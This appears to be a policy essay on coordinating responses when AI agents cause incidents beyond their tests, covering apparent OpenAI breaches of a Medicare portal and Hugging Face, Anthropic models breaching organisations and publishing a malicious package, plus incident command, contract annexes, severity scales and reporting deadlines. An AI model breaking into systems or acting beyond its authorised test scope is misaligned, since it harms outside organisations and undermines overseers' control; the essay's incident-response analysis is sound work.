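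Most of what followed was improvised. The ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian staff on 16 September, then helped arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco for the following week. On 18 September, eight days after the notice, the two sides were still settling who could speak about the breach. A ministerial employee noticed that day that OpenAI had promised to publish other incidents within six or twelve business days, and asked whether the Medicare incident would be among them. The chief information security officer at Services Australia said he would try to get OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the agency's consent.

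The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. That afternoon, a representative of the minister responsible for Services Australia had asked whether the agency had involved the Institute. It hadn't, because it had been focused on checking the flaw and limiting the damage. The representative suggested briefing the Institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Australia had set up the Institute earlier that year, but Services Australia evidently had no established routine for contacting it.

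Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, drawing on the BBC, reports that Altman admitted to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its protocols. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI had documented a way in that required no account or password, and another intruder could have found it too, although Albanese's government considered the harm minor.

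### The Rapid Review

The government commissioned a review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led it with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Some of these bodies had taken part in the response they were reviewing. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, notes that the government did not publish the findings or the report behind them. Outsiders therefore cannot check which failures the review found or how it divided the blame between OpenAI and the agencies.

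The third recommendation is that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases where a model misbehaves or an agent breaks into a system. Another is that it explore legal protection for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The review also calls for options for changing the criminal law, including a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

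Australia has accepted a recommendation to consider a reporting duty, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review sets no reporting rule or start date. The government has separately announced that it will legislate for rapid notification and propose a regulator to enforce it. For now, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explains. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome compulsory reporting.

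A reporting duty on developers might have forced OpenAI to write sooner, but it would not by itself have got the message from Services Australia to the AI Safety Institute. Albanese has said the national AI standards will also require a proper method of notification, which should at least settle where such a message goes.

### When someone else runs the test

OpenAI ran the agents itself in both of these cases. In some others, as in the invented incident, an outside evaluator did the testing.

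Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. A package in a public library can reach people whom the developer and evaluator don't know, so warning them all would require help from the library's operator as well as a list of emergency contacts.

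Other cases involved Irregular, a company that evaluated models from Meta and Google, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator whose own runs reached a real software maintainer. According to Dubach, OpenAI has said that these incidents were separate from the Hugging Face attack. The only similarity was that a test affected someone outside the test.

The AISI case complicates the usual advice to "tell the government". If a government institute runs the test, one part of the government knows at once, but someone still has to tell the maintainer. The maintainer may also want to report the matter to an authority other than the one that caused it. The contract should specify who must warn outsiders, not merely allow the evaluator to do so, because both sides may have reason to keep quiet after the test.

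### How long each step took

The table counts days from the start of each intrusion, which was 11 July for Hugging Face and 19 June, Australian time, for Medicare.

| Case | Developer detects it | Developer tells the victim | A government learns of it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the link with the attack | 9 days | Within 5 days, from Hugging Face; date of any notice from OpenAI unknown | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) |
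| Medicare portal | At most 54 days | 83 days | 83 days (Services Australia), 88 (ASD), 92 (Prime Minister's office) | 97 days |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

The first two rows are not quite comparable. Hugging Face had discovered the attack itself within days and learned from OpenAI's message who was responsible, while Services Australia apparently learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's email. Services Australia, the victim in the Medicare incident, was also part of the government, so that email counts in two columns.

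An agreement on notification could have shortened part of the 92-day Medicare delay. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, at least 29 more before it sent the email, and another nine before the news reached the Prime Minister's office. An agreement could not have shortened the first stage, because nobody yet had anything to report, but it could have shortened the other two, which took at least 38 days in total. Some of the 29 days may have been spent checking the facts, but an agreement could have allowed for that by providing for a short preliminary warning, with details to follow.

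### Failures inside one firm

OpenAI alone made the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack. It let the run continue on 27 June and restarted the tests on 7 July, and no outside organisation had the information to object. It reported to JFrog, the supplier, one day after responders found the compromise. But the agents then used a different flaw, so this prompt cooperation did not prevent the attack.

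OpenAI's remedies are mostly internal as well. They include clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI used the investigation's findings to improve its monitors' detection of this type of behaviour.

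Coordination failed after the agents had reached somebody else's systems. Hugging Face and OpenAI spoke on 17 July without comparing what they knew, and commercial providers had no arrangement for letting a victim analyse an attack. In Australia, OpenAI used a public inbox despite having an office in the country and access to ministers. Services Australia didn't bring in the government's own AI specialists until a minister's office asked about it. All of these failures could have been fixed without new technology, and an agreed contact list would have helped considerably in the Medicare case.

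A company cannot warn others about a problem its own staff have not passed on internally, so OpenAI's internal confusion in June limited what any agreement with Hugging Face could have achieved. A contact list would have made little difference on 27 June, because the responders did not think they had anything to tell an outsider.

### What disclosed cases cannot tell us

These incidents became public in unusual ways. Hugging Face noticed an intruder and chose to announce it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach when it reviewed its records after a different incident, and then decided to write to the agency. If a victim noticed nothing and the developer never searched its logs, the public would not learn of the incident.

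We cannot calculate how often such incidents happen. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, but we don't know how many intrusions it missed, and other developers may have searched less thoroughly or not at all. Incident counts are also a poor guide to which company is safest, because a developer that searches more thoroughly will find more incidents and appear less safe.

The average delay in the table is probably also shorter than the true average. The table ends in November, so it includes an incident from June only if somebody disclosed it within about five months. Later disclosures will tend to add long delays, even if companies are becoming quicker to disclose.

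Neither of the two well-documented cases shows how organisations behave when the stakes are high. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and Albanese called the Medicare breach minor. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. A company that expected prosecution or large claims for damages might share much less, or let its lawyers decide what to share.

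The evidence is also uneven. Australian officials' messages became public because a senator could demand them, whereas nobody has published OpenAI's internal correspondence from 12 August to 10 September. We know the minute when Services Australia informed the ASD, but not who at OpenAI decided to send the email or why the company took four weeks to send it.

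## Deciding in advance who does what

Eight days after OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, the company and Australian officials were still settling who could speak about it. California's fire services had similar trouble in 1970, when fires killed 16 people in 13 days, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, an official timeline, all the agencies cooperated as best they could, but communication and coordination problems hampered them. The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* describes incompatible radios, different words for the same things, unclear lines of authority and supervisors with too many people under them. The worst problem was probably that nobody had set clear objectives.

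In 1971 Congress funded research into a better system, and the next year six state and local agencies joined the Forest Service in a programme called FIRESCOPE. They agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976, and by 1981 the major fire agencies of Southern California were widely using the result, the Incident Command System (ICS). Agreeing on terms took years even though the agencies had a recent disaster to motivate them, federal money and mainly one kind of emergency to plan for. They also had more in common than AI developers, deployers and evaluators do.

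### How incident command works

The first qualified person on the scene takes command, judges the situation and sets objectives. If someone better qualified arrives later, the first person briefs them and explicitly hands over command, so that everyone knows who is in charge.

Every incident involves five functions. The commander sets priorities and approves the action plan and any statement to the press. Operations staff do the hands-on work, such as cutting a firebreak. Planning staff collect information and draw up the plan, logistics staff obtain equipment and food, and finance staff record costs and claims. At a small fire one person may do all of this, but as the fire grows the commander appoints a chief for each of the other four functions.

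Each person has exactly one supervisor. The usual guidance is that a supervisor should direct three to seven people, ideally about five, and that the commander should add a layer when the number gets too high. With five people under each supervisor, one layer gives the commander 5 people, two layers give 25 and three give 125. A developer could use the same structure when its model misbehaves at hundreds of customers at once. One on-call engineer can't talk to every customer, but can direct five colleagues who each look after a group of them.

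Three officers report directly to the commander. An information officer deals with the press and the public, a liaison officer is the contact for other organisations, and a safety officer has the authority to stop unsafe acts. Commanders may have deputies, who must have the same qualifications as the commander and be ready to take over at any time. On that Friday evening, the woman at the evaluator needed a safety officer's authority, and her employer needed a liaison officer.

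### When several organisations hold authority

A single commander is enough when one organisation has authority over the whole incident. But when a fire burns from a national forest into a city, the Forest Service and the city's fire department both have legal duties, and neither can simply take orders from the other. Under unified command, each sends a commander. The commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan, and a single operations chief directs all the crews. Each organisation keeps its legal powers but uses them according to the common plan.

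*Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* concludes that state and federal officials used unified command successfully after the 2005 hurricane. They extended joint decision-making from the top commanders to every level below. The article's four tests for membership of a unified command are, roughly, authority over part of the response, co-location in a shared workplace, parity (equal standing) and a common understanding of the task. The roles of two senior federal officials still remained unresolved.

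An AI incident that crosses company boundaries calls for unified command, because no single party has all the powers needed to respond. A video call could replace the command post. Equal standing is harder to arrange, because a very large developer may not treat a ten-person evaluator as an equal during a late-night incident. The freight company's night manager also may not know what an AI agent is.

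### Where incident command works and where it fails

By 1982 California's agencies used ICS on every wildland fire, and by the Northridge earthquake of 1994 they used it in disasters of all types, according to HSToday, a homeland-security news outlet. Its success at wildfires also depends on training every firefighter in the system and on the agencies reviewing, updating and signing their cooperative agreements every year.

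Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined nine disasters at which federal urban search-and-rescue teams had worked. They concluded that ICS is only a partial solution. It worked best when the responders belonged to a community, the tasks were routine for them, and few new groups and ways of working emerged during the disaster. People in such a community have usually trained together and have reason to trust one another, which an organisation chart cannot provide. Buck and colleagues also doubted that the US government's effort to make ICS the basis for managing every disaster would succeed.

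Organisations can also adopt ICS without becoming good at it. Johns Hopkins University staff who reviewed the unrest in Baltimore in April 2015 found deficiencies in the city's ICS training and its use of the system. According to Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, agencies generally pay more attention to federal requirements to adopt the system than to whether people can do the jobs. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* attributes some of the problems to later revisions, which simplified ICS so much that important management functions weakened.

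All nine disasters involved the same type of specialist team, so the findings of Buck and colleagues may not hold everywhere. Still, they are a reason not to copy all of ICS for AI, because the parties to an AI incident may be strangers and few will have handled one before. Outsiders may also join in uninvited, as did the researcher who stopped WannaCry. The parts most worth borrowing are a named person for each decision, a qualified deputy, and an agreement that people reread and sign every year, all of which take little effort.

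### A lead agency for each sector

Governments also have to decide which of their agencies takes charge. The United States divides its critical infrastructure (essential services such as power and water) into 16 sectors. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, each sector has at least one federal agency as its Sector Risk Management Agency. The Department of Energy has this role for energy and the Environmental Protection Agency for water, as SecurityWeek notes. A presidential directive set out the 16 sectors in 2013, and Congress wrote the agencies' role into law in the defence authorisation act for 2021.

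These agencies lead their sectors but don't command the companies in them. Under the US Code's *Sector Risk Management Agencies* (2021), they provide specialist expertise to infrastructure owners and operators and support the sector's programmes. The 2021 act also made them responsible for risk assessment and emergency preparedness, according to HSToday. A water company therefore knows before an emergency which agency to call, and that agency already understands equipment such as pumps.

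AI does not fit neatly into this arrangement, because it is not one of the 16 sectors but is used in many of them. The freight company belongs to the transport sector, whose lead agencies know freight well but may know little about agents that try out passwords. If the same agent also got into a hospital and a bank that night, each victim would have a lead agency, but no agency would be responsible for the agent. The sector agencies have also not finished preparing for AI. GAO recommended better assessments of AI risks in each sector, but as of July 2026 that work was waiting for a review of federal infrastructure policy, with completion expected at the end of March 2027.

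### A lead institution for each class of crisis

A government could instead assign leadership by type of crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends this as part of a broader method for working out what a government must be able to do, without first predicting which crisis will come.

They begin with four classes of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. For each class they choose three features, each with two possible values, and look for scenarios to fit the eight combinations. For cyber threats, the features are whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval. This prevents planners from collecting variations on whatever worries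 them most. Of the 15 scenarios that once guided US emergency planning, for example, 12 involved terrorism.

In this method, a capability is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a deployed AI system, and the team listed 65 of them. For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could put it together in time without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the capability's effectiveness (E) and harmful side effects (X), each from 1 to 3.

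A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, the score of a capability is

(number of scenarios in which it applies, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2) / (total number of scenarios).

Suppose a capability applies in 24 of 28 scenarios, but has severe side effects in 3 of those and achieves almost nothing in another 7. It passes in the remaining 14, so it scores 14/28, or 0.5.

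In the pilot, the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Institutional mobilisation (roughly, getting the responsible bodies to work on the crisis) and joint action with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. Coordination does well under the no-regret rule because most crises call for it, it usually helps at least a little, and a meeting of the right officials seldom does harm. But when the team counted only actions that could change the course of a crisis (E = 3), institutional mobilisation qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off deployed systems qualified in 32%, the highest share.

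One rating convention probably overstates the value of coordination. Raters assumed that whatever had to follow a capability would be ready, so they rated a crisis committee as though somebody could carry out its decisions. Yet in some loss-of-control scenarios, they judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. A government with an excellent committee but no way to contain the system might achieve nothing. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the ranking as tentative.

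They recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and preferably the specific office within it, and checking which developers, deployers, suppliers and allied regulators would take part in a response. Both steps require few resources. They argue that in earlier crises these networks of responders formed only during the emergency, although the 2008 and 2017 responses also relied heavily on existing offices. In the pilot, the gap between what the scenarios called for and what a competent government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyber threats, which is another reason to start early.

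Some crises may fall into more than one class, however. An agent that breaks into a portal without being told to could count as a cyber incident or a loss of control, and the two lead institutions might each wait for the other to act. The handover rule from ICS would help, because whichever institution hears of the incident first would lead until another expressly takes over.

### Putting the decisions into contracts

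Companies can settle most of the response to a single stray login in their contracts, without a government agency in charge. But these contracts are usually between two parties. The software company has one with the developer and another with the evaluator, while the developer and the evaluator have none with each other. The simplest solution is probably a short annex that all three sign. Evaluators that have tested models from more than one developer, such as Irregular, would also benefit from using the same annex each time.

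The annex should let any member of the evaluator's staff stop a test, and the evaluator should still receive its fee if the stop turns out to be a false alarm. An evaluator working inside a developer's offices needs the same protection. The developer and the software company should also be able to demand a stop, but not a restart while the evaluator objects.

The developer decides whether to revoke a customer's access. The software company can agree in advance that the developer may suspend its account for, say, 24 hours after a credible report from the evaluator, and that it will not sue over a report made in good faith. If the test has its own API key (the password that gives a program access to the model), the developer can block only that key, and the software company's paying customers will stay connected.

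Pausing a whole model affects many people who have nothing to do with the incident, so the developer's senior staff should make this decision. The annex can at least specify what evidence an evaluator must send for them to consider a pause. A government may also force one. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) reports that a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shortly after their release in June. Deployers therefore need a plan for losing a model overnight, whether the developer or a government orders the pause.

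The evaluator is best placed to contact the victim, so the annex needs to let it share whatever the victim must know to protect itself, despite any confidentiality clause. The freight company has signed nothing, but a contract can still give it rights. English law, for instance, lets the parties to a contract give enforceable rights to a class of outsiders, which could include the owners of any system that a test enters by mistake.

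Each organisation should speak publicly about its own conduct, with one of them coordinating the timing. The victim of an intrusion needs a chance to remove details that would help another intruder. But no party should have an unlimited veto over publication, because it could then keep the incident secret indefinitely. A fixed delay of, say, 72 hours gives the victim time to make repairs.

### When nobody answers the telephone

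Some of these decisions cannot wait for a manager. Suppose each manager has an 80% chance of answering the phone on a Friday night, independently of the others. If managers at three companies must all agree, the chance of reaching all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. If each manager has a deputy who is equally easy to reach, the chance of reaching someone rises to 1 − 0.2² = 96% at each company and about 88% at all three. If the person on shift already has permission to act, they don't need to reach a manager or deputy first.

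A standing authorisation is approval given in advance for a specified action. It suits actions that quickly limit the harm and are easy to reverse, such as stopping a test, blocking its outgoing traffic or suspending its API key. The first call to a victim cannot be taken back, but delay can make the harm worse, so the person on shift should be free to make it from a prepared script. Suspending a customer's whole account needs more judgement, so it requires a deputy in the ICS sense, with full authority to act without first ringing a vice-president.

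People who hold standing authorisations will sometimes act on false alarms. An agent that chases unpaid invoices can stop for a few hours without much loss. But if hospital staff rely on a model to sort urgent cases, switching it off might do more harm than the incident, so the annex should require someone to check with the hospital first.

### The roles in the invented incident

The parties might have filled in their annex as follows. The time limits run from the moment somebody notices the problem.

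| Decision or task | Who is responsible | Substitute | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the test | Any member of the evaluator's staff | None needed | At once |
| Copy the logs before anyone deletes them | Evaluator's engineer on shift | Cloud provider's emergency desk | 15 minutes |
| Suspend the test's API key | Developer's on-call engineer | Second on-call engineer | 15 minutes |
| Tell the freight company | Evaluator's incident lead | Software company's duty manager | 30 minutes |
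| Switch off the agent for other customers | Software company's head of operations | Deputy with the same authority | 1 hour |
| Decide whether to pause the model for everyone | Developer's head of safety | Named deputy | 4 hours |
| Speak publicly | Each organisation for itself; the software company coordinates | Named deputy at each | 72 hours |

With these assignments, the woman who notices the strange host name at 10:40 stops the test immediately. The developer suspends the key by 10:55, and by 11:10 the freight company knows about the second account and can close it.

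If no one is assigned to tell the freight company, the first steps go just as well, but the evaluator assumes its client will call, because the client ordered the test. The software company has a large contract waiting for signature and wants to ask its lawyer, who is away until Monday. The developer does not know whose portal it was. The second account stays open all weekend, and anyone who gets its password can use it.

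Other decisions also have to wait until the freight company says how sensitive the shipping records were. Until then, the head of operations cannot judge whether the incident is serious enough to switch off the agent for everyone else, and nobody can write an accurate public statement.

The absence of the developer's on-call engineer would matter less that night, because the evaluator has already halted the machines running the agent. When the parties write their annex, they should take the most care over tasks that nobody else would pick up.

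### How far deployers share responsibility

The annex settles who acts, but not who pays if the freight company loses business. AI companies addressed this question in general terms in the Dumfries House Principles. The National quotes this sentence from them: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran the discussions, with participants from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced the principles' publication on 4 December.

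Deployers can argue that their share of the cost should be small because they cannot inspect or retrain the model, and the developer may change it without asking them. Developers can reply that the deployer chose the task and the passwords, while they themselves saw only a busy account. Incentives support both arguments. If either party never had to pay, it would have less reason to take precautions, such as guarding passwords for the deployer or training agents not to use passwords they come across for the developer.

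The answer depends on what "proportionate" means. Suppose the freight company loses $100,000, and the software company keeps $9 of every $10 its customers pay for the agent and passes $1 to the developer. If the two share the loss in proportion to revenue, the software company pays $90,000. If everyone pays in proportion to fault, the evaluator may owe most of it, because somebody there copied the real address into the test files. The quoted sentence does not mention evaluators, though. "Foreseeable" is also open to argument, but after the incidents of 2026 a company would find it hard to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to enter a real system during a test.

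The principles probably won't settle such a claim. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether they bind anyone, and the Ditchley Foundation says they do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats* reports that the King said at the launch that the principles could never be the final word and that he hoped people would put them into practice. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, says that doing so includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

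British law does not yet make clear who is responsible for the outcomes of AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, includes uncertain legal liability among the problems that arise after deployment. The UKRI TAS Hub, a British research programme on autonomous systems, has argued that people must determine responsibility before they adopt AI. It favours pooling the risk, which generally means that several parties contribute to a common fund or insurance scheme.

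Companies can divide the cost of an incident months later, but they need to agree before a test who can stop it. In fire services, one operations chief directs the crews while finance staff record costs and claims. The parties to the annex could also separate operational decisions from questions of cost by agreeing that the evaluator's insurer will compensate the freight company first and recover part of the money from the others afterwards. The freight company would then not have to wait while they argued about each party's proportionate share.

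## Shared procedures: definitions, severity scales, deadlines and playbooks

A contract can assign every task and still fail if people disagree about what counts as an incident, because its time limits start only when somebody notices one. If the evaluator's instructions mention only "security breaches", an employee who spots an unfamiliar host name on a Friday night could reasonably take it for a typing error and leave it until Monday.

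A playbook for her would cover seven steps: recognising an incident, grading its severity, notifying the people who need to know, preserving the evidence, limiting the harm, exchanging updates between the parties, and agreeing to close the case. The order is approximate, since she should stop the agent before she grades anything.

### Recognising an incident

Public health officials have long had to recognise new kinds of incidents. Until 2007 the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries warn each other of outbreaks, required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new disease that was not on the list, reached more than two dozen countries in 2003. The revised regulations, which bind 196 countries, therefore include a decision instrument for events that are not on any list.

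Governments must always report smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS to the World Health Organization (WHO). For other events, officials answer four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO. Governments may therefore have to report an unusual illness that has harmed very few people so far.

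AI companies could use a similar instrument if they replaced "internationally" with "to other organisations". The stray login did no serious harm, but it was unexpected and could happen elsewhere if other evaluators use the same test files. Two answers would therefore be yes, and the evaluator would have to tell somebody.

Most definitions written for AI are based on harm instead. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, for example to health, property, legal rights or critical infrastructure. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". The login could be either, depending on whether the agent harmed the freight company just by reading its shipping records.

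In February 2025 the OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which has 29 criteria for describing an event, including its date, its severity, the people harmed and the system involved. Governments can adopt the common criteria and add their own, which would let researchers compare reports from different countries. The framework does not require anyone to report and sets no deadline for reporting.

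California and New York do oblige developers to report, but only "critical safety incidents", which the two states define identically. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident, in certain specified ways;
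- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to elicit it.

Only the deception clause can cover a near miss. The login to the freight portal fits none of the four, and an intrusion like the one at Medicare probably doesn't either, since nobody was hurt. Both laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they don't cover the same mistake with a smaller model, however much damage it causes.

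The narrow definition usefully limits the number of reports. California's emergency office would struggle to read one on every unusual login, and a developer that must report everything will soon report carelessly. But a definition that requires injury can't give much warning. Companies could keep the legal definition for reports to governments and agree on a broader one, closer to the one in the health instrument, for warning each other.

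### Grading it

Once people agree that something is an incident, they need to say how bad it is. The best-known scale for technological accidents is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced in 1990. It has seven levels, and each is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Events with no safety significance are rated level 0.

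| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986; Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989 |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 |
| 1 | Anomaly | A minor fault in a safety component, with ample protection left |

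Raters judge an event on three criteria. People and environment (P) covers radiation doses and releases. Barriers and control (B) covers damage inside the plant, such as a melted core. Defence in depth (D) covers how many safeguards still stood between the fault and an accident. The level is the highest of the three results:

level = max(P, B, D),

where P can reach 7, B can reach 5 and D can reach 3.

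Three Mile Island is rated level 5 because much of its core melted, although people outside the plant received very little radiation. A fire at Vandellòs disabled several safety systems but released no radioactive material, and it was rated level 3 solely for weakening defence in depth, the plant's layers of protection. INES can therefore rate a near miss above an accident that slightly injured someone.

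National authorities rate their own events, and the IAEA does not overrule them. The scale is meant for telling the public how serious an event is, much as magnitude is used for earthquakes. The IAEA's manual warns against using it to compare the safety of countries or to decide on an emergency response.

The Fukushima accident exposed several weaknesses in the nuclear severity scale. Japan's regulator provisionally rated the accident level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami. By 15 March, French regulators had spoken publicly of level 6. On 18 March the Japanese regulator rated three of the reactors separately at level 5, and on 12 April it raised the accident as a whole to level 7. Most of the radioactive material had escaped in March, so the April change made it look to the public as if the situation had become much worse when it was slowly improving.

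Critics also objected that the scale stops at 7. Japan's first estimate of the release was equivalent to 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 (a unit of radioactivity), against about 5.2 million for Chernobyl. Fukushima thus received the same grade for about 7% of the release. The geophysicist David Smythe proposed a scale without a ceiling, on which the magnitude is

M = log₁₀(20R),

with R the release to the atmosphere in those units. With these figures Fukushima scores 6.9 and Chernobyl 8.0. Smythe's scale gives zero or no score to accidents that release nothing, though, so it would lose the near misses that INES captures.

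An AI scale could borrow the defence-in-depth criterion fairly directly. On Friday night no firewall separated the agent from the freight portal, and the last safeguard was an employee who happened to read the transcript, so the event deserves a higher grade than its damage alone would suggest. The top of the scale is much harder to design. Nuclear regulators can convert very different radioactive releases into equivalent amounts of iodine, but nobody has a unit that covers both stolen shipping records and help with a biological weapon. The OECD avoids the problem by using terms that rise from hazard through serious incident to disaster, but this leaves more to the judgement of whoever fills in the form.

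Fukushima also suggests keeping the published severity grade separate from the one used to decide whom to alert. An evaluator's staff member does not need seven levels to make that decision during an incident. A simpler rule would work better, such as one that says she must call the developer's on-call engineer whenever an agent touches a system whose owner did not agree to the test.

### Notification deadlines and their record

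The health regulations give national authorities 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event and, if they conclude that they must notify the WHO, another 24 hours to do it. If the WHO asks a country about a rumour, the country must give a first reply within 24 hours. Each country must also have a focal point that the WHO can reach at any time. Services Australia had no such contact when OpenAI wrote to its public inbox.

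Compliance has been mixed. American laboratories confirmed a second case of a new swine influenza on 17 April 2009, and the government notified the WHO the next day. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa probably began in December 2013, but Guinea did not notify the WHO until March 2014, mainly because nobody had recognised the disease. At the end of 2019, the WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on a city website. It asked China for information on 1 January 2020 and received it on 3 January, later than the rules allow.

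A notification deadline does little if a country cannot detect the outbreak. The regulations gave governments until 2012 to build laboratories and surveillance, and only about a fifth reported meeting that deadline. The WHO also cannot penalize a country for reporting late, and prompt reporting often leads other countries to impose restrictions. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had restricted travel from southern Africa.

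American deadlines for reporting AI incidents differ despite the shared definition. California developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the codified section reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

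The laws also count their deadlines from different points. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to establish a reasonable belief that one has. A developer therefore can't delay the deadline by postponing its formal decision. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, so a developer could argue that suspicion is not discovery.

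The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets specific deadlines. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). They have 10 days to report a death and 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, the latter according to a summary by the law firm BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

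### The invented incident under each clock

The stray login alone may trigger very few of these duties. To see how the deadlines can conflict, suppose the agent also changed a delivery address before anyone stopped it, and on Tuesday morning a driver breaks a finger at the wrong loading dock. The developer hears of the accident at nine that day and has good reason to suspect the agent, but needs until the following Monday to confirm the connection. The table counts the Friday of the test as day 0.

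| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Login only | Login and injured driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract annex | Evaluator to freight company | Friday, 11:10 pm | Friday, 11:10 pm |
| EU data protection law, if personal data are at risk | Freight company to data protection authority | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to state office | Nothing due | Day 7, if this is "loss of control" |
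| California's SB 53 | Developer to state office | Nothing due | Day 19 or day 25, if this is "loss of control" |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer to the EU's AI Office | Day 5, if this is a "serious cybersecurity breach" | The same, and day 19 or day 25 if the harm to health is "serious" |

The freight company has the firmest legal deadline for reporting the login, although it knows the least about what happened. Under EU data protection law, an organisation has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If nobody calls the freight company on Friday, the 72-hour period does not start, and the people named in its shipping records learn nothing.

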